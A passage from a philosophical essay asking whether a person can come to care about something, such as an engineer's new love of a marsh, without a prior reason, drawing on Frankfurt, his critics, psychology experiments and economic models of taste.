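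Suikkanen, in *The Possibility of Love Independent Reasons*, criticises a different step. Frankfurt infers that nobody has reasons independent of what she loves, because nobody can recognise an important difference without relying on what she loves. Suikkanen gives a parallel argument about belief. A person can judge whether a new experience is good evidence only by relying on what she already believes, so it would follow that she never has a reason to believe anything her old beliefs don't support. His example is the Japanese soldiers who went on fighting on Pacific islands for decades after 1945 and dismissed everything the Americans showed them as propaganda. Most people would say the soldiers had good reason to believe the war was over but couldn't see it.

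This seems right, and it is a strong objection to the claim that all reasons come from love. It is weaker against the bootstrapping objection, which is about how things look to the agent. The soldiers fit premise 2 rather well, because they interpreted excellent evidence through their old beliefs and so did not form a new one. If the engineer had a reason in May that she couldn't see, that reason doesn't explain how she came to care.

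Moran's objection is more useful here. He agrees that an inquiry into how to live has to start from the cares, needs and goals a person happens to have. But scientific inquiry has to start from existing beliefs too, and nobody thinks this makes it circular. An inquiry would be circular only if the inquirer couldn't revise her starting points. Frankfurt could reply that whenever someone revises one care, another care must have led them to do so. He would have to argue for this, though, and the corresponding claim about belief is doubtful, because an unexpected observation can overturn a belief that everything else the person believed supported.

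The circle is a problem for someone who has no cares, or who refuses to rely on the ones she has. The engineer is in neither position. When she arrives at the marsh, she already cares about her sister, paying her mortgage and doing her job well. Frankfurt's argument leaves open whether she reasons from these cares to a new one. To support blindness, he needs the further claim that love doesn't need reasons even when they are available.

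### Loving first and valuing afterwards

Frankfurt's main evidence for this claim is what parents feel for their children. In *Some Mysteries of Love* (2000), he says that he loved his children before he knew much about their personal characteristics. He adds that whatever value they have in their own right would not be a compelling reason to rank them above many things he loves much less. They are precious to him because he loves them, and he thinks love generally works this way. This is his version of the bestowal account.

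The love of being alive is an even clearer case. People treat the fact that something would keep them alive as a reason to do it, though few first worked out that their lives were worth preserving. Frankfurt thinks people want worthwhile projects because they intend to go on living and would rather not be bored. He rejects Williams's suggestion that a person's projects give him his reason for going on living, which he thinks is true only of the seriously depressed. He supposes that natural selection made people love living, and he denies that this love rests on any reason.

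If he is right, premise 1 is too strong. When a boat sinks and a man swims for the shore, people understand why he does it without his explaining what he finds good about being alive.

But the man has presumably loved being alive for as long as he has loved anything, so we learn little from his case about how new cares begin. A parent's love for a newborn is a better test because it is new. Yet a father who is asked why he loves this baby can answer that she is his daughter. That isn't a merit of hers, and it wouldn't lead anyone else to love her, but it looks like a reason, and he was aware of it before he held her. Frankfurt can say that being her father merely caused him to love her, but it is not obvious that the father would say the same. Evolution has also presumably shaped people to love their babies, and there is no comparable explanation for why an engineer would come to care about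 marshes.

Frankfurt allows that the perceived value of a thing can arouse love for it, and denies only that love requires this. He also points out that everyone recognises many valuable things in which they reasonably take no interest. The engineer, for example, might judge in May that the marsh is unusually fine and not care about it at all. These concessions make it hard for Frankfurt to hold that caring always comes before valuing.

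The natural way to make Frankfurt's view consistent is to distinguish what is valuable from what is important to a particular person. The engineer thinks the marsh is valuable in May, but it becomes important to her only in September. Its importance to her could then depend on her caring, as Frankfurt says. But that dependence wouldn't show that she had no reason to start caring, because the marsh's value could have been her reason.

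Frankfurt would say that the fineness of the marsh was only a cause of the engineer's care, and he warns that people often mistake what causes them to love something for a reason to love it. No doubt they do, but many causes are also reasons. The smell of smoke can cause a person to believe that something is burning, and it is also a good reason for her to believe it. To defend blindness in the engineer's case, Frankfurt would have to show that the fineness of the marsh moved her as a fever might, not as smoke does. The example of parents can't show this, because by his own account the perception of value played no part in it.

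### Finding out what one can't help caring about

The best argument for premise 1 was that a care without a reason looks like a compulsion. Frankfurt distinguishes the two in another way, using his idea of volitional necessity.

According to Frankfurt, love involves two such necessities. A person can't help loving what she loves, and so she can't help treating its good as a powerful reason to act. She may learn this about herself only when she has to act, as the engineer does when she finds that she can't sign the order for the pumps, even though she may believe the contract obliges her to. She didn't choose this limit, and she can't remove it by choosing differently.

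An addict, like a lover, can't help what he wants. For Frankfurt, the difference is that the addict submits to his craving unwillingly, while the lover is wholehearted in her love. Frankfurt imagines suddenly wanting to kill his own son, whom he adores. The desire is real, but it horrifies him, and he does everything he can to keep it from affecting his actions. He denies that it gives him even a weak reason to kill his son. On his view, a desire by itself gives a person only the problem of what to do about it. It becomes properly the person's own when he identifies with it, that is, when he accepts it as expressing what he wants.

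One test is whether the engineer would like to be rid of her dread of the pumps. If she would, it is a compulsion, but if she would fight anyone who tried to cure her of it, the dread is her own, whether or not she can say anything in the marsh's favour. This is a serious reply to the argument for premise 1 because it distinguishes caring from compulsion without mentioning reasons.

On this view, it also doesn't matter how the care began. Aristotle thought that people are responsible for their characters because they helped to produce them. Frankfurt disagrees, and says that people become responsible by identifying with some of their attitudes, wherever those attitudes came from. He thinks a person's will is free when it is in harmony, and he allows that this harmony could come from causes outside her control, or even from blind chance. A fever could therefore leave the engineer with a love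 of marshes that was fully her own. Many people will find that hard to accept, although they may be less troubled by a love of marshes that came from a rainy childhood, which a person doesn't choose either.

A harder question is why identifying with a care should settle anything, since the fever might have produced the engineer's approval of her new love along with the love itself. Frankfurt answers that if she is wholehearted, nothing in her opposes the love, so she has no position from which to challenge it. This explains why she won't challenge the love, but not why she is better off than when she had doubts. Jech (2009) argues in *Wholehearted Love* that Frankfurt can't show wholeheartedness to be desirable for everyone unless reason, or something else, gives people grounds for caring about some things and not others.

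Moran adds that people can become wholehearted by caring about less. If the engineer is torn between the marsh and the families who would live in the houses, she could end the conflict by ceasing to think about the families. Her will would be more unified, but she would be ignoring half of the problem. Moran suggests that being torn may sometimes be the healthy response to a complicated situation.

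Moran also questions how much follows from the fact that people can't love at will. People have that kind of immediate control over very little of what they do. He gets himself to work on most days, but not simply by deciding to. Beliefs are a closer comparison. Nobody can choose to believe that it is raining, but people still believe it for reasons. Frankfurt compares the necessity of love with the necessity of logic, and says that both feel liberating. But someone who follows a proof and can't help believing its conclusion has an excellent reason to believe it. If love is like that, then the engineer's inability to stop caring is no evidence that she started without a reason. Davenport goes further and rejects Frankfurt's arguments for volitional necessity altogether.

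### Are such cares arbitrary?

Suppose those months outdoors had left the engineer attached to the contractor's rubbish skip instead. She checks on it at dawn, worries that someone will take it away, and wouldn't want to be cured of the attachment. On Frankfurt's account, it is hard to say what would be wrong with this, apart from the burden on her. Susan Wolf objects that the things people care about should be worth caring about. A person who devotes herself to a skip seems to have made a mistake, even if she is happy with her devotion and can't help it.

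Frankfurt has several answers to worries of this kind. One, in *Some Mysteries of Love*, is that nobody can fairly accuse people of loving arbitrarily, because they don't control what they love. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks his view lets people make things valuable by deciding to. It doesn't answer Wolf, because her complaint isn't that the engineer chose the skip carelessly, and a person can be unable to help caring about something silly.

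He is also unsure what it means to call something unworthy of love. Perhaps it means that loving it demands too much sacrifice, or that loving it would be demeaning. He wants to reject the question of whether his children are worthy of his love, because his love was never based on an assessment of them. If they turned out to be ferociously wicked, he might come to regret loving them, but he suspects that he would love them anyway. This is believable, and it shows that love can survive the discovery that its object is bad. But his regret would also need an explanation. He mentions that loving them might threaten his hope of leading a decent life, so the standard by which he would regret his love comes from something else he cares about. A critic will say that the wickedness itself would be regrettable, whatever he hoped for.

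Frankfurt allows that people can be wrong about what to care about. The engineer may discover that loving the marsh conflicts with something she loves more. She may have misunderstood the marsh, or misjudged what looking after it would involve. She may also be wrong about herself and find, when the time comes, that she can easily sign the order. He thinks that once she has learned as much as possible about the marsh and herself, there is nothing else for her to get right. If other people love things that require them to destroy what she loves, there may be no error on either side, and they will have to keep apart or fight. He calls this discouraging, but says it is a fact of life and not a fault in his theory.

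Frankfurt sets one further limit. Hume said that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Frankfurt agrees that someone with this preference need not have made a logical mistake, but says everyone would think him insane. The defect is in his will, since he is ready to make a choice that other people couldn't bring themselves to make under any circumstances. Someone who loved death, disability or misery for its own sake would be incomprehensible in the same way. Frankfurt traces these limits to human nature and thinks they give morality all the objectivity it needs.

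This gives a defender of blindness a replacement for premise 1. A final care would make sense if other people could imagine loving such a thing, even if the person herself saw nothing in its favour. A love of marshes would pass this test, but a love of agony would not. The skip is a harder case because most people can't really imagine loving one, but the idea isn't horrifying either, and nothing in Frankfurt's list of universal human concerns (staying alive and uninjured, having some contact with other people, avoiding chronic pain and endless boredom) excludes it. So the test probably won't satisfy Wolf.

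A realist can also accept everything Frankfurt observes here and explain it differently. The realist will say that people can't understand the love of agony because agony is plainly bad, while Frankfurt thinks agony is bad because people can't help caring about avoiding it. Both would expect people to be baffled, so the bafflement doesn't support either explanation over the other.

Frankfurt's theory has moral consequences that are harder to accept than its verdict in the case of the skip. Suikkanen considers a rapist who loves neither his victim nor any moral ideal. If all reasons come from what a person loves, this man has no reason not to rape her. Frankfurt can still call him wicked and explain why people are angry with him, but he can't say that the man has any reason to stop. Suikkanen is more certain that the rapist has such a reason than of any premise Frankfurt could use to prove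 otherwise, and it is hard to disagree with him.

However, Suikkanen and Wolf both object to the bestowal account, and blindness does not depend on that account, because it is a claim about how cares begin. Someone could think that the marsh was valuable before anyone cared about it and that the rapist has every reason to stop, and still think that the engineer's love began with some pleasant mornings and no reason. If the marsh is worth caring about, the engineer's care meets Wolf's demand, even though the marsh's worth didn't cause that care.

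This more modest kind of blindness avoids the charge of arbitrariness, since a person can ask afterwards whether her new care has a worthy object and try to give it up if it doesn't. But she would have to judge this by the cares she has by then, which include the new one. When the engineer reviews her love of the marsh in September, she approves of it partly because she loves the marsh. Her older cares can still give her reasons against it, for example if she notices that she is neglecting her sister. But they may not help her judge whether marshes are worth loving, because by premise 3 none of them grounds the new care. Anyone who wants the review to be more than a formality has to explain how else she could recognise the worth of the marsh, and if she could do that in September, she might have been able to do it in June.

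### How a care without a reason can give reasons

Suikkanen raises another problem for Frankfurt. It seems that a person needs "reasons in" to get "reasons out". If the engineer had no reason to love the marsh, it is puzzling that loving it should give her a reason to risk her contract. He points out that this is even stranger if she didn't choose to love it, since it is unclear why only an attitude outside her control should be able to create reasons.

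Frankfurt answers that part of loving something is treating its good as a reason to act. He describes a man who sees two people drowning, one of them his wife, whom he loves. Williams had said that if the man stops to consider whether it is permissible to save her first, he has had one thought too many. Frankfurt thinks that even the thought that she is his wife is unnecessary, and that if the man needed any reason to jump in beyond seeing her in the water, he wouldn't truly love her.

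That is a good description of loving someone, but it shows only that the man treats her distress as a reason. People can treat things as reasons when they aren't, as when a gambler treats a run of losses as a reason to expect a win. Suikkanen credits Michael Bratman with noticing the missing step from what a person who loves something takes to be a reason to what is one.

A desire-based theory of reasons, such as the one Ventham defends in *You Only Get Out What You Put In*, would supply the step. On this theory, a person's desires explain what she ought to do. If Em wants hot coffee, she ought to warm the jug, and if she stops wanting it, nothing supports that "ought" any more. The theory doesn't require Em to have had a reason for wanting coffee. If the theory is correct, the engineer's new care can give her reasons however it began.

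Ventham answers two objections, both called bootstrapping. The first is that desires produce contradictory instructions. Philippa wants to be a great philosopher, so she ought to get out of bed and work. But it is a cold morning and she also wants to stay in bed, so she ought not to get up. Ventham replies that these are different oughts, because each is relative to a different desire or set of desires, and that they conflict only in the way that Philippa's desires do. Similarly, people often say that someone legally ought to do one thing and morally ought to do another. Neither claim has to be about what the person ought to do all things considered.

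According to the second objection, desires are the wrong kind of source. Wanting something shouldn't be enough to create an ought, especially when the desire is foolish or cruel. If Beadie wants to hurt others, it seems to follow that she ought to kick the puppies. Ventham accepts this ought but denies that it is moral or has more authority than the desire it came from. An immoral desire produces an immoral ought, and a passing whim produces a weak one. She compares oughts to physical forces. Pulling on your bootstraps does exert a force, and the only mistake is expecting it to lift you off the ground.

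For the engineer, this means that her reasons for protecting the marsh are only as good as her care for it. Ventham lists several things that affect how important a desire is to a person: how strongly she feels it, how often it returns, how well it fits with her other desires, and how far she identifies with it. The engineer's care might do well by all of these measures, and none of them depends on how it started. So a defender of blindness can explain how she now has reasons to protect the marsh even though she had no reason to begin caring about it.

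The engineer wants to know whether to give up a contract for the sake of a marsh, but learns only that she ought to relative to her love of the marsh, and ought not to relative to her wish to pay off her house. Ventham quotes Benjamin Kiesewetter's complaint that this kind of ought isn't the one that matters when people deliberate, and replies that the weaker oughts still count in deliberation, much as every force still acts on an object that moves in only one direction. But forces combine on their own, whereas the engineer has to decide how much weight to give a care that is three months old. The strength of her feelings won't reassure her if she wonders whether she cares about the marsh only because she has spent too long alone in the fog.

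Frankfurt would not accept the theory as it stands, because he denies that a mere desire gives a person any reason. If Beadie were horrified by her wish to kick the puppies, he wouldn't have to say that she ought to do it. If she were wholehearted about it, he would be in much the same position as Ventham. Frankfurt and Ventham both explain what follows once someone has a new final end, but not how Beadie or the engineer came to have one.

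### Likings that arise without reasons

Psychologists can show that causes alone sometimes make people like things. In evaluative conditioning, experimenters repeatedly show people something neutral, such as an unfamiliar picture, alongside something they already like or dislike. People then tend to like the neutral thing more if it was paired with something they like, and less if it was paired with something they dislike. Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues (2010) combined 214 studies in *Evaluative Conditioning in Humans* and found an average effect of 0.52 standard deviations, usually considered medium-sized. A picture doesn't become better by appearing next to a photograph of a puppy, so the liking seems to have no reason behind it.

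The effect was larger, however, among people who had noticed which things went together. They may have treated the pairing as information, as though the experimenter were recommending the picture. Conditioning would be better evidence for blindness if it also worked on people who noticed nothing. Olson and Fazio reported such an effect in 2001, using a task in which people watched for certain targets in a stream of images that also contained the pairings. In a replication with 1,478 participants, Tal Moran and colleagues (2021) found a small effect when they used the original test to exclude people who had noticed the pairings, but none when they used three other tests. So it is not clear that people acquire likings in this way without noticing the pairings.

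Repeated exposure is closer to what happened to the engineer. In *Exposure Effects in the Classroom*, Moreland and Beach (1992) chose four women of similar appearance and had three of them attend a large college course for five, ten and fifteen sessions, without interacting with the students. The fourth never attended. At the end of the term, the students rated pictures of all four and found the women who had come more often more attractive, although the visits had done little to make them seem familiar. The students had no obvious reason to prefer the woman who had attended most often. But with only one woman for each number of visits, some of the difference may have been due to the women themselves.

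Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017) later reviewed the exposure experiments in *A Re-Examination of the Mere Exposure Effect* and found that liking tends to rise with repetition at first and then fall. If exposure were all that happened to the engineer, we might expect her to have tired of the marsh by August.

A student who finds a woman in a photograph attractive doesn't yet care about her. He isn't anxious about her welfare, and he won't think he has let himself down if he forgets her over the summer. People can also like something for its own sake without caring about it. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Frankfurt's *The Reasons of Love* recounts his example of someone who wants an ice cream cone simply for the pleasure of eating it. That doesn't mean he cares about it. If the shop is closed, he will be disappointed for a minute or so, and he won't try to keep the desire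 alive.

For a liking to become a final care, a person has to become attached to the thing's continued existence or its good, and want to stay attached. Suppose that in July someone offers the engineer a pill that would make her indifferent to marshes. If she only enjoys her mornings there, she might well take it, since her job would be easier and she could enjoy something else. If she cares about the marsh, the offer will alarm her, because she will think about what would happen to it once nobody worried about the pumps. The experiments measure something like her enjoyment, and they don't show whether similar causes could also produce her alarm.

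Frankfurt could say that they do, but that it takes longer. Laboratory studies last an hour, and the engineer was at the marsh for months. He might add that someone who already loved the marsh would be expected to have her thoughts about it, just as parents find their children remarkable. That could be true of her, but the thoughts might also have come first. To find out, we would need to know what she was thinking in June, when she had begun to stay late at the gauges but wasn't yet much bothered by the pumps.

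## Is every new care an earlier care in another form?

A defender of proto-cares would say that the engineer's love of the marsh grew out of something she already had well before June, perhaps since childhood, so it was never new enough to fit premise 3. People often talk about themselves in this way. A man who takes up beekeeping at fifty may say he had been looking for it all his life without knowing what it was.

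To answer the objection, a proto-care has to be unformed enough for the later care to seem new, but definite enough to give the person a reason. It is hard to find something that is both. Work on practical reasoning, infant attachment and consumer choice suggests quite different candidates.

### Making a vague end specific

In the 1970s and 1980s, French government bodies and their main contractor spent about half a billion francs on Aramis, a transport system in which a passenger would sit down, enter a destination and arrive without stopping or changing. Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, points out that a tired commuter might want someone to build this at once, but that the goal was still too vague for anyone to ask a supplier to bid on a part. Part of designing Aramis was deciding what people wanted. Personal ends can be just as vague, as when someone wants satisfying work but has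 no particular work in mind.

Aurel Kolnai and David Wiggins both rejected the view that deliberation is a search for means to fixed ends. Wiggins drew on Aristotle, for whom the things that promote an end include whatever would count as achieving it, as well as what would cause it. In *Specifying ends*, Richardson (1994) defines specification as a relation between two ends or two norms, distinct from deducing a conclusion from a rule and from finding a means. He says the ends people start with need not apply without exception to every possible act, so they can be qualified. He also accepts a general form of the view that reasons depend on motives, so he can't simply dismiss the Humean.

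Suppose the engineer had wanted for years to look after something that would outlast her, and in September she decides that the marsh is that thing. Looking after the marsh is what achieving her old end would consist in, not a means to it. She can therefore value the marsh for its own sake while the old end gives her a reason to, much as someone can value a quilt for its own sake because she loves her grandmother. Many of the changes that people describe as discovering a vocation are probably like this, and the defender of proto-cares is right about them.

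But an orchard would also have outlasted her. *Specifying ends* grew out of Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, which had taken up the problem of how a person can make an end specific without being arbitrary. Part of the answer is that her other ends, which may conflict, bear on the choice. The engineer understands drainage and dislikes ladders, so the marsh suits her better than the orchard. This could be a good reason for taking on the marsh, but she won't give it if someone asks her what makes the marsh so valuable.

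In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz doubts that choosing among the possible forms of an end amounts to deliberating about the end itself. A man can wonder whether to wear the maroon tie without wondering whether to wear a suit. Richardson could reply that specifying an end may change it, because a person who has qualified her end no longer wants quite what she wanted before. But she must already have a relevant end to specify. The engineer as first described wanted to do her job, pay off her house and be home by winter, and caring about the marsh is not a more specific form of any of these ends.

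### What early attachment leaves behind

Between about six and twenty-four months, infants become attached to the person who mainly looks after them. They stay close to her, explore from beside her, return when something frightens them and protest when she leaves. Freud took the mother to be the model for every later love, which would make this bond an obvious proto-care. But Wonderly, in *Early Relationships, Pathologies of Attachment, and the Capacity to Love*, argues that the bond isn't love, because loving someone involves caring about her for her own sake. Most philosophers think caring takes abilities infants lack, such as grasping that something is important. The infant instead has a need for security, by which Wonderly means confidence in one's well-being and competence as well as a feeling of safety.

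On Wonderly's account, early attachment helps to form a capacity that makes it easier to value other people later. A child whose caregiver responds reliably learns to calm herself, to notice what other people feel and to be comfortable depending on them. She comes to believe that she is worth caring for and to expect that others will be there. Her adult attachments develop the capacity further. Part of the evidence comes from psychopathy and addiction. Psychopaths have difficulty forming attachments and becoming emotionally invested in others, and an addicted person may be so occupied with the drug that he has little attention left for anyone he loves. Researchers have linked both conditions to early attachment problems, though Wonderly notes that not every case stems from them. The association also doesn't show that a person needs a secure infancy in order to care about anything.

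If the account is correct, the engineer could love a marsh at forty partly because someone came when she cried. But the same capacity would equally have allowed her to love an orchard, or the families who were going to live in the houses. It helps explain how she was able to care about the marsh, but it doesn't give her a reason to. That fits the mild reading of premise 2, on which a person's history only puts her in a position to see reasons, and premise 3 could still be true of her.

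Perhaps her need for security carried over, and the marsh steadied her as her mother once had. That need would give her a reason to want the marsh within reach, but she wants it to exist even if she can never go back. Wonderly thinks that needing someone can be part of loving him. She imagines a woman with a splendid opportunity that will put her out of reach for years, whose partner responds only with joy and offers to help her pack. The woman might reasonably be disappointed that he doesn't need her more. But Wonderly also thinks that need is not enough for love without valuing the other person in his own right, and the defender of proto-cares has to trace this valuing to something earlier.

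Infancy may even provide a counterexample to his view. If infants can't care about anything, then each child at some point begins to care about her mother for her mother's sake, when before she only needed her. That looks like a new final care, and perhaps everyone's first. The defender could reply that infants do care in some simple way, and Smuts's claim that some animals care gives this reply some support. He would then have to show that the infant is already concerned for her mother and not just distressed when her mother is away.

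### The same preference with more practice

Economists usually take people's tastes as given and leave others to explain how tastes change. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) instead treat tastes as stable over time and similar among people, and explain differences in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes, broadly understood. One of their examples comes from Alfred Marshall, who observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker answer that his taste stays the same while he gets better at listening.

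In Stigler and Becker's model, people want concert tickets only as a means to music appreciation, which they produce from tickets, time and skill. Past listening builds up the skill, which Stigler and Becker call a form of consumption capital. As it grows, the same hour of listening produces more appreciation, so each unit of appreciation costs less. This cost is a "shadow price" because nobody sells appreciation.

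For example, suppose an hour of music yields S units of enjoyment. S starts at 1 and rises by 0.5 with each hour heard, while any other pastime always yields 2 units an hour.

| Hour | Enjoyment from this hour of music | Total from music so far | Total from another pastime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 13.5 | 12 |

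Someone with four hours to fill gets 8 units of enjoyment from another pastime and 7 from music. If she has six hours, she gets 12 from the other pastime and 13.5 from music, so it is worth sitting through the dull part. A beginner who considers only the next hour will never start. But if a friend drags her to three hours of concerts, the fourth hour will yield 2.5 units, and from then on she will choose music without encouragement. She will seem to people who know her to have acquired a new love, but in the model she has preferred more enjoyment to less throughout. A unit of enjoyment from music took her an hour at the start, and by the sixth hour it takes about 17 minutes.

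In this example the earlier preference grounds the later behaviour, but only because music is a means to enjoyment, so the listener has not acquired a final end. In Stigler and Becker's own version, music appreciation is itself among the things the listener wants from the beginning. That is closer to a proto-care, though it is strange to attribute that want to someone who has never heard a string quartet. Callard's *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) treats coming to appreciate classical music as a move into a new domain of value, which familiar kinds of reasons can't explain.

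Growing skill could well explain why the engineer came to enjoy her mornings at the marsh more. But it doesn't explain why she wants the marsh to survive even when nobody is there to enjoy it, or why a pill that would make her indifferent to marshes would alarm her, even if it came with a more enjoyable pastime.

The economist might reply that the engineer also enjoys knowing the marsh is safe, and that she would lose this enjoyment. Schmidtz answers a similar suggestion about people who help others for the "psychic" reward. He imagines Bob helping a woman across the street and then telling her that he would rather a bus had hit her, but that he had to help her in order to feel good. Bob is absurd because people get this reward only if they care about the person they help. The engineer's relief that the marsh is safe likewise depends on her caring about the marsh, so the care can't come from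 wanting the relief.

### Wanting something to live for

Schmidtz describes another way an old end can lead to a new one. As a teenager, Kate has no idea what she wants to do with her life, but she wants to settle on something. She decides to become a surgeon, goes to medical school and comes to pursue surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her original aim a *maieutic* end, from the Greek for midwifery. A person achieves such an end by acquiring other ends.

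This differs from making a vague end specific. A two-mile run is a way of getting exercise, and the runner still wants exercise while he runs. Kate's years of training are not a way of settling on a career, because she has already settled on one. That teenage aim is gone, but she still has a reason to be a surgeon. If she had wanted surgery only for the prestige, she would have no reason to continue once she stopped caring about prestige.

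Schmidtz argues that a person's reasons for choosing an end can differ from her reasons for pursuing it. This is his reply to the natural objection that if Kate chose surgery in order to have a career, then surgery is a means to having one. He may have cultivated his love of writing partly because he knew it would help him find a university job, but it doesn't follow that he will stop wanting to write when he retires. He says that whether people's reasons change in this way is an empirical question about their psychology, which definitions can't settle.

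The objection is harder to answer when the older end never goes away. Schmidtz suggests that choosing a career, a spouse or a cause serves a general end of finding things to live for. Kate may still have this end after she has found several such things, and perhaps she pursues each of them for the sake of that end. In Schmidtz's example, Kate's husband dies in a car accident. If her devotion to him had been only a way of having someone to live for, it would now serve no purpose, and she should drop it and look for a replacement. Instead she grieves, and she can't go back to thinking that many other men would do as well. The general end may have led her to look for a husband, but by the time he died, her devotion to him no longer depended on it.

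This account convincingly explains how a final care can come out of a search without being a means to whatever prompted the search, but it doesn't fully support the defender of proto-cares. A career in law would also have satisfied Kate's wish for a career, so the wish was not an unformed love of surgery. It gave her a reason to have some end or other, but it didn't make surgery look worth caring about. Similarly, a cash prize for admiring a dull painting gives people a reason to try to admire it, but the painting looks as dull as before.

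Something else must therefore explain how surgery came to matter to Kate. Schmidtz says that people grow into their choices, partly through habit and partly because they are uncomfortable being at odds with them. If no option stands out, it can be rational to pick one and hope to grow into it. But habit and discomfort sound like causes rather than reasons. Unless Kate also comes to see something good in surgery while she practises it, a defender of blindness could have described the last step in the same way. She is still better placed than someone who loves surgery because of a fever, since she had a reason to put herself through the process and some idea of where it would lead.

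The engineer wasn't looking for anything to live for. Schmidtz allows that an end can simply grip a person, and he thinks acquiring it is still rational in a sense if doing so served some end she had at the time, even if she never thought of it that way. That could be true of the engineer if her life away from work had been rather empty. But premise 1 requires something that makes the marsh worth caring about from her point of view, and a benefit to her that she hasn't noticed can't do this.

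Schmidtz also suggests that the wish for something to live for may begin with the instinct to survive, which he thinks weakens in people who find nothing to survive for. Once people have found other ends, they want to survive partly for the sake of those ends and no longer seek bare survival. He compares the original desire to a launching pad, which serves its purpose by being left behind. A proto-care is supposed to remain in the care that develops from it, so Schmidtz has described an alternative to proto-cares.

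### Could anything count against a proto-care?

With a little ingenuity, anyone can find an earlier care behind any new one. If the engineer had become devoted to the contractor's rubbish skip, a defender of proto-cares could say that she had always felt for neglected things. If she had fallen in love with the pumps, he could point to an old fascination with machinery, or with power. But if no change could count against the claim that all new cares develop from old ones, the claim doesn't help to explain the changes that occur.

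Schmidtz makes this complaint about psychological egoism, the view that people only ever act for their own benefit. Some egoists explain every apparent counterexample by appealing to psychic rewards. This protects the theory by removing its predictions, such as that soldiers won't die for their countries or that nobody will give anonymously to charity.

Stigler and Becker have faced the same charge. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, a Mises Daily article that borrows their title, Callahan (2001) observes that a man who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year would ordinarily say that his tastes had changed. Callahan accuses Stigler and Becker of defining such changes "out of existence" by describing them all as changes in consumption capital. Others have stretched the method a long way. Dabbs (2021), in *Virtue Non Est Disputandum?*, models even virtue as a form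 of human capital rather than a taste.

Stigler and Becker have a better answer than most defenders of proto-cares because their model makes testable predictions. They distinguish beneficial addictions, such as music, in which past consumption makes later consumption more productive, from harmful ones, such as heroin, in which it makes later consumption less productive. As a heroin user's capacity for euphoria falls, he needs more heroin for each unit of euphoria. If he still wants almost as much euphoria, he will take more of the drug while getting less out of it. A music listener, by contrast, needs less time for each unit of appreciation as she gains experience, so she will spend more hours on music only if she wants enough extra appreciation to outweigh the time saved. The model therefore predicts that a tax will reduce consumption of beneficially addictive goods much more than that of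 harmfully addictive ones. It also predicts that older people will adapt less to a permanent change in their surroundings, even if they have the same tastes as young people, because they have fewer years in which to benefit from new skills.

These predictions give the economic model content, but they don't show that the underlying taste was there all along. In the worked example, S could instead measure how much the listener has come to like music, without changing any number in the table. Survey data don't easily distinguish these possibilities either. *Demand*, a survey of research on the demand for the arts, cites Italian evidence that people who take part in musical activities listen to all kinds of music, while non-musicians mostly listen to popular music. Practice may have given the musicians skill or changed what they like, or they may have taken up music because their tastes were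 already broad.

Stigler and Becker would not be much troubled by this. They claim that economists can usefully treat tastes as stable. They admit that this hypothesis is "trivial" in one way, since adopting it only means applying ordinary economic reasoning as far as it will go, but they also call it a "demanding challenge" because researchers who adopt it may not give up on that reasoning too early. This seems sensible as advice to researchers, since it is worth checking whether the engineer has merely acquired a new skill before concluding that she has a new care. But the advice could be good even if the check sometimes shows that she does have a new care. Stigler and Becker also say that they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. That question is much like the question of why the engineer came to care about the marsh and her colleague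 did not.

A proto-care must have definite content to explain anything about her in particular. Suppose it is tenderness towards living things. Her boredom at the draining of the earlier marsh then counts against her having had it. The defender may say that the tenderness was dormant because she hadn't yet learned to see what was living there. He may be right, but the more dormant he takes it to have been, the more it resembles a mere disposition to come to care. If it was active enough to give her a reason, it should have left some trace, and some people who come to love marshes will have no such trace in their past.

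He could make the proto-care vaguer. Stigler and Becker quote the sociologist Herbert Blumer, who thought that a new fashion begins as vague inclinations and dissatisfactions, which innovators then give a definite form. Similarly, the engineer may have been restless in May without knowing why. But restlessness could have turned into a love of almost anything, so whatever directed it towards the marsh explains most of the new care, and that was not an earlier care.

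A better defence appeals to several proto-cares at once. Most people have some feeling for living things, and Schmidtz thinks most also have an unchosen desire to be good at what they do. Many like to be needed. Each of these has definite content, and there is evidence for each in the engineer's earlier life. The marsh was alive, it rewarded her skill, and by September it had nobody else to defend it. No single earlier care explains her devotion, but together they might, and the combination could feel entirely new to her.

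This would explain a good deal, and many new cares probably begin this way. One can test it by asking what would satisfy the engineer. Suppose the county offers to move the snipe to a larger reserve nearby, where they will do better, and to put her in charge of its water levels. The offer should satisfy her feeling for living things, her wish to do good work and her wish to be needed. If she accepts gladly, the defender was right about her. If she still can't bear what will happen to the old marsh, part of her care goes beyond those earlier motives. He might dismiss this remainder as mere familiarity, but he would then concede that part of a final care can arise from causes alone.

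### Wanting to care about what is worthwhile

One earlier care seems able to cover every case. Perhaps the engineer has always wanted, in a general way, to care about whatever is worth caring about. If the marsh is worth caring about, she got what she wanted when she came to love it. The same would be true of the cello, astronomy and her sister. Every later care would be derivative, and premise 3 would never apply to anyone with this wish.

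The proposal has content, because it excludes cares that the person herself regards as worthless. It partly resembles Schmidtz's general end of finding things to live for, and his example of the widow applies here too. Kate may have wanted to love someone worthy of it, but she isn't grieving over having one fewer worthy person to love. If the engineer's care rested only on a general wish like this, she would regard the marsh as one satisfactory example among many, and an equally worthwhile orchard would console her for its loss.

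The engineer also can't learn from her wish which things are worthwhile. Someone who wants to believe what is true and sees that it is raining forms a true belief, as she wanted, but her reason for it is what she saw. Nobody would call the belief a more developed form of her love of truth. In the same way, a wish to care about worthwhile things might lead the engineer to pay attention to the marsh, and might make her glad later that she had, but it could not be what made the marsh look worthwhile.

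A defender can fairly reply that the wish still helps to explain the engineer's new care. Her colleague may agree that the marsh is valuable and feel nothing, and perhaps she differs from him in wanting her cares to match her judgments. That would explain how a judgment of worth could move her without any norm of reason requiring it to. But she would first have to judge the marsh valuable, when none of her other cares gave her any interest in it. Small children are also a problem for this defence, since they come to love people and animals before they could have any view about what is worthwhile. The defender could say that children have the wish in the form of a readiness to respond to what is good. But that readiness is a capacity, like the one Wonderly describes, and a child could have it without yet caring about anything.

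## Can the will adopt an end because of a value the agent did not already want?

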